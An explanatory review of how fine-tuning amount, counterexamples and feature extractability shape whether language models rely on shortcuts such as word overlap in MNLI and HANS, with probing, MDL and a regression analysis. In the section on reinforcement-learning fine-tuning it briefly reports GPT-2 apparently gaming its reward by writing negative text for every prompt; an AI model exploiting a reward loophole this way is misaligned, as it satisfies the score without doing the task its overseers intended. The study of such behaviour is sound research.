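# Does the amount of task-specific fine-tuning change what features models rely on?

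## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to rely on a feature?

Most language and image models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large and broad dataset without a particular task in mind. A language model, for instance, learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. In fine-tuning, someone trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for one task or one kind of behaviour. It is often hard to tell what a model has learned from fine-tuning, because a dataset nearly always allows more than one way of reaching the right answers.

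The usual example comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, give the premise "the lawyer followed the judge" and the hypothesis "the judge followed the lawyer". The premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, because the two people have swapped roles. But every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever that happens will get the pair wrong.

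A feature is a property of the input that a model can detect and use in its output, such as word overlap or who did what to whom. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ has a given feature and 0 if it does not. Lovering and colleagues call the feature a "target feature" (here, a core feature) if some function $f$ gives $f(t(x)) = y$ for every possible example $x$ with right answer $y$, including examples outside the training data. Every other feature is spurious. In NLI, the core feature is the relation of meaning between the two sentences. A spurious feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data is called a shortcut, and so is a decision rule based on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the second sense, describing shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder test conditions.

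The interpretability literature also uses "feature" in a narrower sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure among a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. This definition assumes much of what fine-tuning studies are trying to find out, so the looser sense is a better starting point.

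### MNLI and HANS

The running example uses MultiNLI (MNLI) as its training set. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) took premises from ten genres of American English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct (labeled entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction), so the three labels are roughly equally common. The training portion has 392,702 pairs.

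A model fine-tuned on MNLI could learn the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs with this full overlap. The shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 of them and the wrong answer in 261, so about 90% are labeled entailment. Presumably people reuse many of a sentence's words when they write something that follows from it, and seldom rearrange them all to write something false. The 261 counterexamples probably overstate the evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops ("I don't care", "I care"). A model could handle those by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

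To test whether models had learned this shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, which is a test set built so that a shortcut and the core feature give different answers. They wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right answer in only half of the templates. In some of the failures, the hypothesis reorders words from the premise, as with the lawyer and the judge. In others, it copies a run of consecutive words or a whole clause from the premise. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

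They then fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that was state of the art at the time, on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored at least 95% where the answer was entailment. Where the answer was non-entailment, it scored 16% on the general overlap cases, 4% on the unbroken stretches and 16% on the clauses, and it scored 0% on pairs with subject and object swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%, so a score of 0% is stronger evidence of a consistent habit than a middling score would be. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both kinds of answer, so the difficulty of the sentences alone doesn't explain BERT's errors.

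MNLI's in-distribution test set could hardly have exposed this, because its full-overlap pairs are rare and presumably favor the same label as those in training. HANS is out-of-distribution, which *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) describes as coming from a different distribution from the training data.

### Presence, use and causal role

A feature can be present in a model's internal representation without playing any part in its decisions. The HANS results therefore don't show that BERT fails to represent who followed whom.

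Researchers test for presence by probing. They freeze the model, record its activation vector $h$ for each input, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property from $h$. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and the function $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means that the property is decodable from $h$. By this test, BERT represents the relevant facts. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered semantic roles, such as who is the agent of "follow", with more than 90% accuracy. Presence is also a matter of degree, and a feature's extractability is how easily a probe can decode it.

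But a model may not use a property that a probe can decode from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with NLI models older and simpler than BERT. They trained some of them only on MNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. A probe for tense still reached about 83% accuracy on one such model, the same as for a model trained on an equal number of unrestricted pairs. Most of the accuracy above chance (50%) came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the researchers trained the same type of model on ordinary MNLI from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. A good deal of what a probe finds in a fine-tuned model may therefore be left over from pretraining.

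Another weakness of probes is that they too can take shortcuts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that did well on their training sets but failed on negated sentences, and compares them to NLI models that track word overlap instead of entailment.

Whether a model uses a feature is a question about its behaviour. A challenge set tests this directly with inputs that have the shortcut but lack the core feature. If the model makes the errors that following the shortcut would produce, it is behaving as though it uses the shortcut. Another way is to split an ordinary test set into groups and measure accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the pair contained a negation word such as "never",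 which in MNLI tends to go with contradiction. BERT's accuracy on the test data was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group, although it had fitted at least 99.9% of the training pairs in every group. Because the test sentences come from the same source as the training data, odd vocabulary or stilted templates cannot explain the drop. Like a challenge set, this method requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

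Scores on tests such as HANS need careful interpretation for two reasons. First, they can vary widely between runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, while accuracy on the subject-object swap ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The amount of fine-tuning was the same in every run, so comparing two amounts with one run each tells us very little. Second, results on one test may not carry over to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested models on seven out-of-distribution sets during fine-tuning. After controlling for in-distribution accuracy, they found no consistent relation between progress on one set and progress on another. A good HANS score is therefore evidence only about the shortcuts HANS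 tests.

Even a bad HANS score leaves open what inside the model produces it. Some other property that travels with overlap might be doing the work. To show that a feature is causally necessary, one has to intervene: take the feature away and see whether the output changes. In amnesic probing, researchers find the direction $w$ along which a probe reads off a property and delete it from the activations,

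$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this to BERT's word predictions. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information left word prediction where it was, at about 94%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information, such as noun or verb, cut it from 94% to 62%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had next to no correlation with the damage done by removal.

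Barez and colleagues point out that a model may still have used information even if removing it changes nothing, because the model can hold redundant copies or reach the same answer by another route. Interventions that increase activity are weaker evidence still, since they can show that a component affects the output but not that the model needs it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports one such intervention on HANS, using Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. Several of the model's attention heads help to process syntax, and multiplying their output by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%. Those heads seem to have some effect on the task, but a gain of under three points, with accuracy still close to chance, does not establish much more.

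### Four meanings of "amount"

"More fine-tuning" is at least as ambiguous as "relies on". It can mean more distinct examples, longer training (more update steps or more passes over the same examples), or more counterexamples in a dataset of any size. It can also mean that the weights move farther from their pretrained values, a distance that can be written as $\lVert \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pretrained}} \rVert$. That distance depends on the data and the number of steps, but also on separate choices such as the learning rate (the size of each update).

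Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model for one epoch on a random half of MNLI, then wants to double the amount of fine-tuning. The researcher could do this in two obvious ways.

| | Starting point | Twice the data | Twice the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct pairs | 196,351 | 392,702 | 196,351 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Update steps, at 32 pairs each | 6,136 | 12,272 | 12,272 |
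| Distinct full-overlap counterexamples | about 130 | 261 | about 130 |
| Counterexamples as a share of full-overlap pairs | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Distance moved by the weights | needs measuring | needs measuring | needs measuring |

The two experiments use the same number of update steps, but the model sees more distinct examples with twice the data than with twice the passes. If HANS accuracy rose with twice the data but stayed flat with twice the passes, the new examples would be the likely cause. A study that ran only the experiment with twice the data could not separate the effect of new examples from the effect of extra steps.

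Neither experiment changes the proportion of counterexamples, which can matter a great deal. McCoy and colleagues enlarged the MNLI training set by about 8%, adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs, none of them identical to a pair in HANS. Half of these contradicted the overlap shortcut, so the number of full-overlap counterexamples rose from 261 to roughly 15,000. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, and its MNLI score hardly changed. Describing this only as 8% more fine-tuning would be misleading because it would leave out the increase in counterexamples.

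The proportion of counterexamples also depends on the denominator. Counterexamples make up 11% of MNLI's full-overlap pairs and less than 0.07% of all its pairs. Lovering and colleagues calculate the proportion over the whole dataset. In their synthetic experiments, they held the training set at 200,000 examples and varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50%. Their 10% rate is therefore a much larger share of the training data than the 10% that people quote for MNLI, which counts only full-overlap pairs.

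### Two opposite expectations

More fine-tuning could plausibly increase or decrease a model's reliance on the shortcut. Both predictions start from the pretrained prior, the preference among features and behaviours that a model has from pretraining.

On one view, pretraining teaches the model a great deal about who does what to whom, and a little fine-tuning should be enough to connect that knowledge to the task. Further training on MNLI then rewards the overlap rule about eight times as often as it penalises it, so the model should come to rely on that rule instead. Its HANS accuracy should therefore fall as fine-tuning increases, even while its MNLI accuracy rises.

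On the other view, the model starts with a crude prior and the dataset corrects it. Sentences that share their words usually do mean similar things, so a model may well rely on overlap before fine-tuning. There is some evidence that models can do this without task-specific fine-tuning by the experimenter. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, prompted a set of chat models, now old, with HANS pairs. On pairs whose hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch of the premise, LLaMA2-Chat-13B was right 99.7% of the time when the answer was entailment and 6.0% of the time when it was not. GPT-4 scored 95.8% and 73.5%. The smaller model's failure may partly reflect a tendency to answer "entailment" whatever the input, and chat models have had plenty of training after pretraining, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, if the reliance on overlap comes first,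 a small dataset will do little to correct it. More than nine in ten random samples of 128 MNLI pairs contain no full-overlap counterexample. Only larger samples contain many, so HANS accuracy should rise with the amount of data.

We can't decide between these views from MNLI alone. Every additional 1,000 random pairs include, on average, between five and six full-overlap pairs where the shortcut works and 0.7 where it fails. If the first view is right, the pairs where it works should dominate. On the second view, a model that already gets those pairs right should learn little from them and most from the rare pair it gets wrong.

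## What decides which feature a model adopts when several fit the data?

BERT represents who followed whom well enough for a probe to decode it, and MNLI contains a few hundred pairs that contradict the overlap rule, yet BERT still relies on overlap after fine-tuning. To explain cases like this, Lovering and colleagues proposed that a model's choice depends on how extractable the core feature is after pretraining, compared with the shortcut, and on how much evidence against the shortcut the fine-tuning data provides through counterexamples. If the core feature is easier to extract, a handful of counterexamples should be enough, or even none. If it is much harder to extract, the model may stick with the shortcut despite seeing many.

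On this account, either of the two opposite expectations about MNLI could be right, depending on the pair of features. Most experiments that test the account fix the size of the fine-tuning dataset and vary the counterexamples, so "amount" here means the amount of evidence against the shortcut.

### Measuring extractability

A probe's accuracy is an imprecise measure of extractability. Given enough data, a probe might detect almost perfectly both whether a sentence contains the word "dog" and whether "dog" is the subject of "run", although the subject relation is surely harder to learn. Lovering and colleagues therefore used minimum description length (MDL), which also accounts for the effort a probe needs. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov had applied MDL to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

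Imagine two people who have the same list of sentences. Only one of them knows which sentences have the feature, and she has to send those labels to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block at one bit per label. Both of them then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. If the classifier gave the correct label a probability of $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit if it was guessing and about 0.014 bits if it was 99% sure. They retrain on everything sent so far, move on to a larger block, and repeat. If $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $\theta_i$ is the classifier trained on them, and there are $S$ blocks, the total is

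$$\text{MDL} = t_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j).$$

A feature's minimum description length (MDL) is small if the classifier learns the feature from a few examples and large if it learns slowly. The relative extractability of the core feature is the ratio $\text{MDL}(s)/\text{MDL}(t)$, where $s$ is the shortcut and $t$ is the core feature. A ratio above 1 means that the core feature is easier to extract. The evidence against the shortcut is the shortcut-only rate, $|D_{s\text{-only}}|/|D|$, which is the share of training examples that have the shortcut without the core feature.

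Lovering and colleagues' probe is unusual because they did not freeze the model, so training could change all its weights. They therefore measured something close to how quickly fine-tuning would teach the model a feature if no other feature were competing with it.

### Artificial sequences and English sentences

The researchers first tested the account on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of a 2. The core feature was one of four properties: the sequence contains a 1, it begins with a duplicate, it has two equal neighbors, or its first number equals its last. Initially, half of the 200,000 training sequences had both features and half had neither. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of the training set with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the core feature.

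The network was small and had no pretraining. "Contains a 1" was slightly easier for it to learn than the shortcut, with a ratio of 1.26. The other three ratios were 0.002 or less. With "contains a 1" as the core feature, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training set were counterexamples. With "first equals last", it kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The ratios for the hard features are useful for little more than ranking them. For the two hardest, classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted, which pushed the MDL above 200,000 bits, the number needed to send 200,000 labels with no classifier.

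Counterexamples of this kind show that a 2 isn't sufficient for a positive label, but they don't rule out that it's necessary. No training sequence had the core feature without a 2, so a network could label every sequence correctly by requiring both. The networks given the harder features did badly on test sequences that had only the core feature.

In the second experiment, pretrained models had to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, all generated from templates. In one dataset, the core feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps the shortcut. There were 20 such datasets, each starting from 2,000 examples. The five models were BERT, RoBERTa (a version of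 BERT with more pretraining), T5, GPT-2, and an older type of network in which only the word vectors (GloVe) were pretrained.

For each model and dataset, the researchers found the lowest shortcut-only rate at which the model's F-score (a measure of accuracy) exceeded 0.99. They correlated this rate with extractability across the 20 datasets. A negative number in the "ratio" column means a model needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was relatively easy to extract.

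| Model | Ratio, MDL(s)/MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

These correlations are strong for BERT and RoBERTa, and in the datasets with the highest ratios, the models learned the core feature without any counterexamples. But for RoBERTa and GPT-2, the shortcut's extractability alone is nearly as good a predictor as the ratio. For these two models, the ratio seems to reflect mostly how easy the shortcut is to extract, perhaps because the shortcuts varied more in difficulty than the core features did. Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that the results are correlational. They did not make a feature more extractable and then check whether the model used it more.

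A rate of 0.1% means 200 counterexamples in the experiment with number sequences but two in the one with English sentences. Within each experiment, the rate and the number of counterexamples rise together, so neither experiment can show which of the two matters.

### Learning a feature and learning to prefer it

If extractability comes from pretraining, more pretraining should change which features a model adopts. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this by pretraining twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

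They fine-tuned every model on 20 ambiguous tasks, made by crossing four linguistic features with five surface features. In one task, all the positive examples had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative examples had neither. A model could learn either rule and get every training example right. The two rules gave different answers on the test sentences, which came from different templates than the training sentences so that a model couldn't succeed by recognizing a template.

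The researchers scored each model with a linguistic bias score. This is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the answers that the linguistic rule would give,

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the positive and negative test sentences that the model labels in line with the linguistic rule, and $FP$ and $FN$ count those it wrongly labels positive and negative. The surface rule gives the opposite answer on every test sentence. A score of 1 therefore means that the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 that it always follows the surface rule, and 0 that it favors neither.

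A model can only prefer a feature it represents, so the researchers also fine-tuned each model on unambiguous versions of the tasks. Most models did almost perfectly. Only those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled, and only with two of the linguistic features. On the ambiguous tasks, though, all twelve models pretrained on less data than RoBERTa-base mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for linguistic features, and even it chose the surface rule much of the time.

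Counterexamples changed this, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of them. The researchers replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences in which the two rules disagreed and the label followed the linguistic one. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule with somewhere between 10 and 30 counterexamples. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 30 and 100, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. The shortcut mattered too, as most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples but tended strongly to rely on whether a sentence was in title case.

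Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features long before they learn to prefer them. This seems to conflict with the two-factor account because it suggests that preference involves more than extractability. But accuracy on the unambiguous tasks was already too close to its ceiling to show further improvement, and a feature can keep getting quicker to learn after that point. MDL would detect this, but the study didn't measure MDL. The jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words also rests on one model, whose pretraining corpus was more varied than the others', so the amount of pretraining data may not fully explain it.

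### Availability in image models

Some features may be easier than others for a network to learn, even without pretraining. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. These correspond roughly to evidence and extractability.

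They generated inputs from two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c.$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions, and the sizes $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that the sign of its $z$ matches the label. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would.

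When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut's signal was much larger, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. Linear models had almost none of this bias, but networks with a single hidden layer of nonlinear units had it, and deeper networks had more of it. The researchers also proved a version of this result for a simplified two-layer network.

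The same thing happened with images. In one experiment, the color of a circle was the shortcut and the color of a square was the core feature, and a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied too heavily on the circle when the circle covered more of the image. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of land or water, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its color raised accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong label. Most of these networks had no pretraining, but the Waterbirds result also held for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so pretraining evidently does not remove the bias toward whatever takes up the most room in the input.

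Predictivity and availability are hard to separate outside such constructed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability at different levels of correlation with the correct label, and found that availability rose with the correlation. By that measure, having fewer counterexamples in a dataset makes a shortcut easier to extract as well as more predictive, so the two factors would reinforce each other.

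*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) found that the shortcuts models learned most easily took a smaller proportion of counterexamples to neutralize, whereas Lovering and colleagues' account predicts a larger one. The two studies used different criteria for success, which may explain some of the conflict. Shinoda and colleagues looked for the point at which a model did equally well on examples that fit the shortcut and examples that broke it, and a model can reach that point without doing especially well on either. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rule found with template sentences will hold for natural text.

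### Rewards and prompts

Developers also adapt language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a score, or reward, for the text it produces instead of from right answers. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with this method on GPT-2. The model received film reviews as prompts and earned a high reward for continuing in a positive tone if the core feature was present and in a negative tone if it was absent. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

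The harder the core feature was to extract, the more counterexamples the model needed before it earned high rewards on prompts that had only the shortcut. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, it needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50%. The 50% figure is somewhat doubtful because every counterexample calls for negative text, and at high rates in that task the model's reward collapsed on prompts that had both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write negative text for every prompt, which would earn full reward on the counterexamples without using the core feature. Results were also mixed on prompts that had only the core feature, where the loophole in the number sequences appears again. The experiment supports the account for the easier tasks but provides little evidence about the hardest.

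A model can also prefer one feature over another without any fine-tuning. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put 16 labeled examples in a prompt, chosen so that two features predicted the labels equally well, and then tested the model on inputs where the features disagreed. Some of the tests used MNLI sentence pairs, with entailment and word overlap as the two features. GPT-3 followed overlap in 69.5% of the test pairs. A later version with instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow instructions) followed overlap in 39.2% and mostly followed entailment. The later version also had different pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole difference.

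The researchers then replaced eight of the 16 examples with counterexamples, which is a high rate (50%) but a small count. Averaged over several tasks, GPT-3 followed the intended feature in 52.4% of answers, up from 39.5% but still only about chance. GPT-3 did about as well when the examples had meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long", in place of 0 and 1, or came with a one-line explanation. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that words describing the task can have some of the effect that the two-factor account attributes to counterexamples.

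### Do probes predict what fine-tuning will choose?

Lovering and colleagues argued that one can view a probe as a measure of a pretrained model's bias toward certain features. If so, a researcher could probe a model before fine-tuning to predict which feature it will adopt. Later measurements of "feature strength" tested a similar idea on a much larger scale, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model.

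The measurements covered 37 features of text, including its language, its tone, whether it contains code and whether it lies. For each pair of features, the training data confounded them completely. A model might learn to separate Spanish code from English prose, for example, and then face Spanish prose and English code. If it grouped the Spanish prose with the Spanish code, it had learned language. The margin of victory for feature $A$ over feature $B$ turned out to be close to a difference between two ratings,

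$$d(A, B) \approx r_A - r_B,$$

much as with chess ratings. With ratings fitted to all the other pairs, this formula picked the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models. For linear probes on the frozen model, it did so 96.5% of the time. Each method, then, has a fairly stable ranking of features.

Feature strength in fine-tuning agrees only loosely with strength in probing. Across the 37 features, the rank correlation was 0.63, and across individual pairs the correlation between the margins was 0.52. An earlier list of 21 features had given 0.87. The disagreement comes mainly from features added later, which were safety-related ones, such as lying, and short inserted marks, such as a random string. When a probe averages over a whole passage, a feature's strength is roughly how far it shifts the average activation. Fine-tuning often gives an inserted mark more weight than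 that shift would suggest, possibly because the model can learn to attend to the one place where the mark appears.

The weak agreement is partly due to where the activations were probed. At the last position before the model answers, the size of the shift in activations had a rank correlation of 0.85 with strength in fine-tuning. Lovering and colleagues' classifier could also change all of the model's weights, so their extractability is itself a result of fine-tuning, which may be one reason it predicts the results of fine-tuning so well. The weak agreement therefore doesn't refute their correlations, but it weakens the more useful claim that one can infer a model's preferences from its frozen representations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives another reason to doubt that claim. Even after a network had learned to compute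 several features, its representations gave some of them much more weight than others, depending on factors such as which it had learned first.

Two other findings are harder for this account to explain, because the feature the model adopts changes even though extractability and evidence barely do. If the prompt names the intended feature during fine-tuning ("classify the passage by how many specific numbers it uses"), the model usually moves toward that feature, although its representation of the passage barely changes. How the values of the two features are paired can also matter. A model trained to separate confident, happy text from hedged, sad text learned mood, but when the training data paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it learned confidence. Extractability and evidence therefore seem to be two important factors among several. AI agents wrote and ran much of the code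 behind these measurements, and the researcher in charge put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%.

Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest of the 37 features. A classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn a different feature that correlated with lying in its training data. In Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much larger model, all the safety-related features became stronger in fine-tuning, harmfulness most.

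Other recent work on language models mostly concerns only evidence. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from human preferences, on data where the spurious correlation was either 10% or 90%. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best on every task. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* reports that language models come to associate sentence structures with subject areas, and that these associations can override a prompt's meaning. Syntax is the shortcut in this case, whereas it was the core feature that BERT neglected on HANS, so a general preference for linguistic structure wouldn't protect a model from every shortcut.

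### The rate or the number of counterexamples

The same rate can stand for very different numbers of counterexamples.

| Fine-tuning data | Training examples | Counterexamples at 0.1% | Counterexamples at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences (Lovering and colleagues) | 200,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Ambiguous tasks (Warstadt and colleagues) | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| English sentences (Lovering and colleagues) | 2,000 | 2 | 20 |

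MNLI contains 261 full-overlap counterexamples, which is less than 0.07% of its pairs but more than the English datasets contained at a counterexample rate of 10%. Whether MNLI offers a lot of evidence against the overlap rule or hardly any depends on whether the number of counterexamples or their proportion matters.

The feature strength experiments varied the number and fraction of counterexamples separately. For both fine-tuned models and probes, the outcome depended on the number rather than the fraction. This makes sense if a model learns something from each counterexample and loses little by seeing more examples it already gets right.

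There is also evidence that the rate of counterexamples matters. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image models that were large enough to fit every training example. Removing examples that agreed with the shortcut raised the rate of counterexamples without adding any, and it lowered the error on examples that contradicted the shortcut. They attribute this to such models tending toward whichever solution requires memorizing the fewest examples. When nearly all the data fits the shortcut, a model can adopt it and memorize the exceptions. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found signs of this. A small set of neurons had a large effect on accuracy for the exceptions in the training data and almost none for the other examples. Relying on a shortcut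 and memorizing the exceptions could also explain how BERT fitted nearly all of its MNLI training pairs and still did badly on its worst group of test pairs.

Preference data raises the same issue. *WorldPM* (2025) found that models of human preferences relied less on style as their training data grew. But *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited preference data, because it comes from the data's distribution. Unlimited data would contain unlimited counterexamples at an unchanged rate, so in that setting their number cannot be all that matters. The paper builds on a remedy that changes the distribution by adding pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious attribute.

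The reliability of the core feature may explain why these findings differ. In the feature strength experiments, the core feature predicted every label, so each counterexample was clear evidence against the shortcut. People's preferences are noisier. If the core feature is sometimes wrong, the shortcut carries real information about the label, and it is reasonable for a model to use it to some extent, as Hermann and colleagues' ideal classifier did. More data from the same source would only reinforce that reliance. Memorization is a second reason the rate of counterexamples could matter, at least in models large enough to store them. Both explanations could apply to MNLI, where a larger random sample contains more counterexamples but not a higher rate of them.

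## Why should the amount of data matter in theory?

A linear regression with two features that starts from pretrained weights is simple enough to solve exactly, which makes it a useful first case for working out how a larger sample should affect a model. "Amount" here means the number of distinct examples, $n$.

### A regression with two features

Suppose a model predicts a label $y$ as $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, where $x_c$ is the core feature and $x_s$ is the shortcut. The features and the label are all +1 or −1, each equally often. Pretraining has left the model with weights $w_0$, and fine-tuning finds the weights $w = (w_c, w_s)$ that minimize

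$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error on the fine-tuning examples. The second is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, with strength $\lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(n\Sigma + \lambda I)\,w = n b + \lambda w_0,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between the features, $b$ contains each feature's correlation with the label, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This assumes that the correlations in the sample match those in the population, which is only roughly true of small samples.

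On a challenge set, the two features disagree, so the model's answer depends only on which weight is larger. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the features, subtracting one row of the equation from the other gives

$$w_c - w_s = \frac{\lambda\,(w_{0,c} - w_{0,s}) + n\,(b_c - b_s)}{\lambda + n\,(1 - \rho)}.$$

Three datasets give three quite different results.

In the strong-shortcut case, the model starts at $w_0 = (1, 0)$, relying entirely on the core feature. In the fine-tuning data, the core feature matches the label in 80% of examples (a correlation of 0.6) and the shortcut in 95% (a correlation of 0.9). The two features have a correlation of 0.54 with each other. The core feature can match less than 100% of the time if some labels are wrong or if the model detects the feature imperfectly. As $n$ grows, the weights move towards (0.16, 0.81), and the shortcut's weight overtakes the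 core feature's at $n = \lambda/0.3 \approx 3.33\lambda$.

Suppose the model inherits a shortcut, so it starts at $w_0 = (0, 1)$, with no weight on the core feature and a weight of 1 on the shortcut. The two features are uncorrelated, and only the core feature is correlated with the label, at 0.9. More data shrinks the shortcut's weight toward zero, and the core feature's weight overtakes it at $n = \lambda/0.9 \approx 1.11\lambda$.

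When the two features are identical, both match the label in every training example, and the data determine only the sum of their weights, which approaches 1. If the model starts at $w_0 = (0.5, 0)$, the difference between the weights stays at 0.5, so the model ends at (0.75, 0.25) however large $n$ becomes.

| $n/\lambda$ | Strong shortcut | Inherited shortcut | Identical features |
|---|---|---|---|
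| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.50, 0.00) |
| 1 | (0.73, 0.25) | (0.45, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.17) |
| 10 | (0.31, 0.67) | (0.82, 0.09) | (0.74, 0.24) |
| 100 | (0.18, 0.80) | (0.89, 0.01) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Limit | (0.16, 0.81) | (0.90, 0.00) | (0.75, 0.25) |

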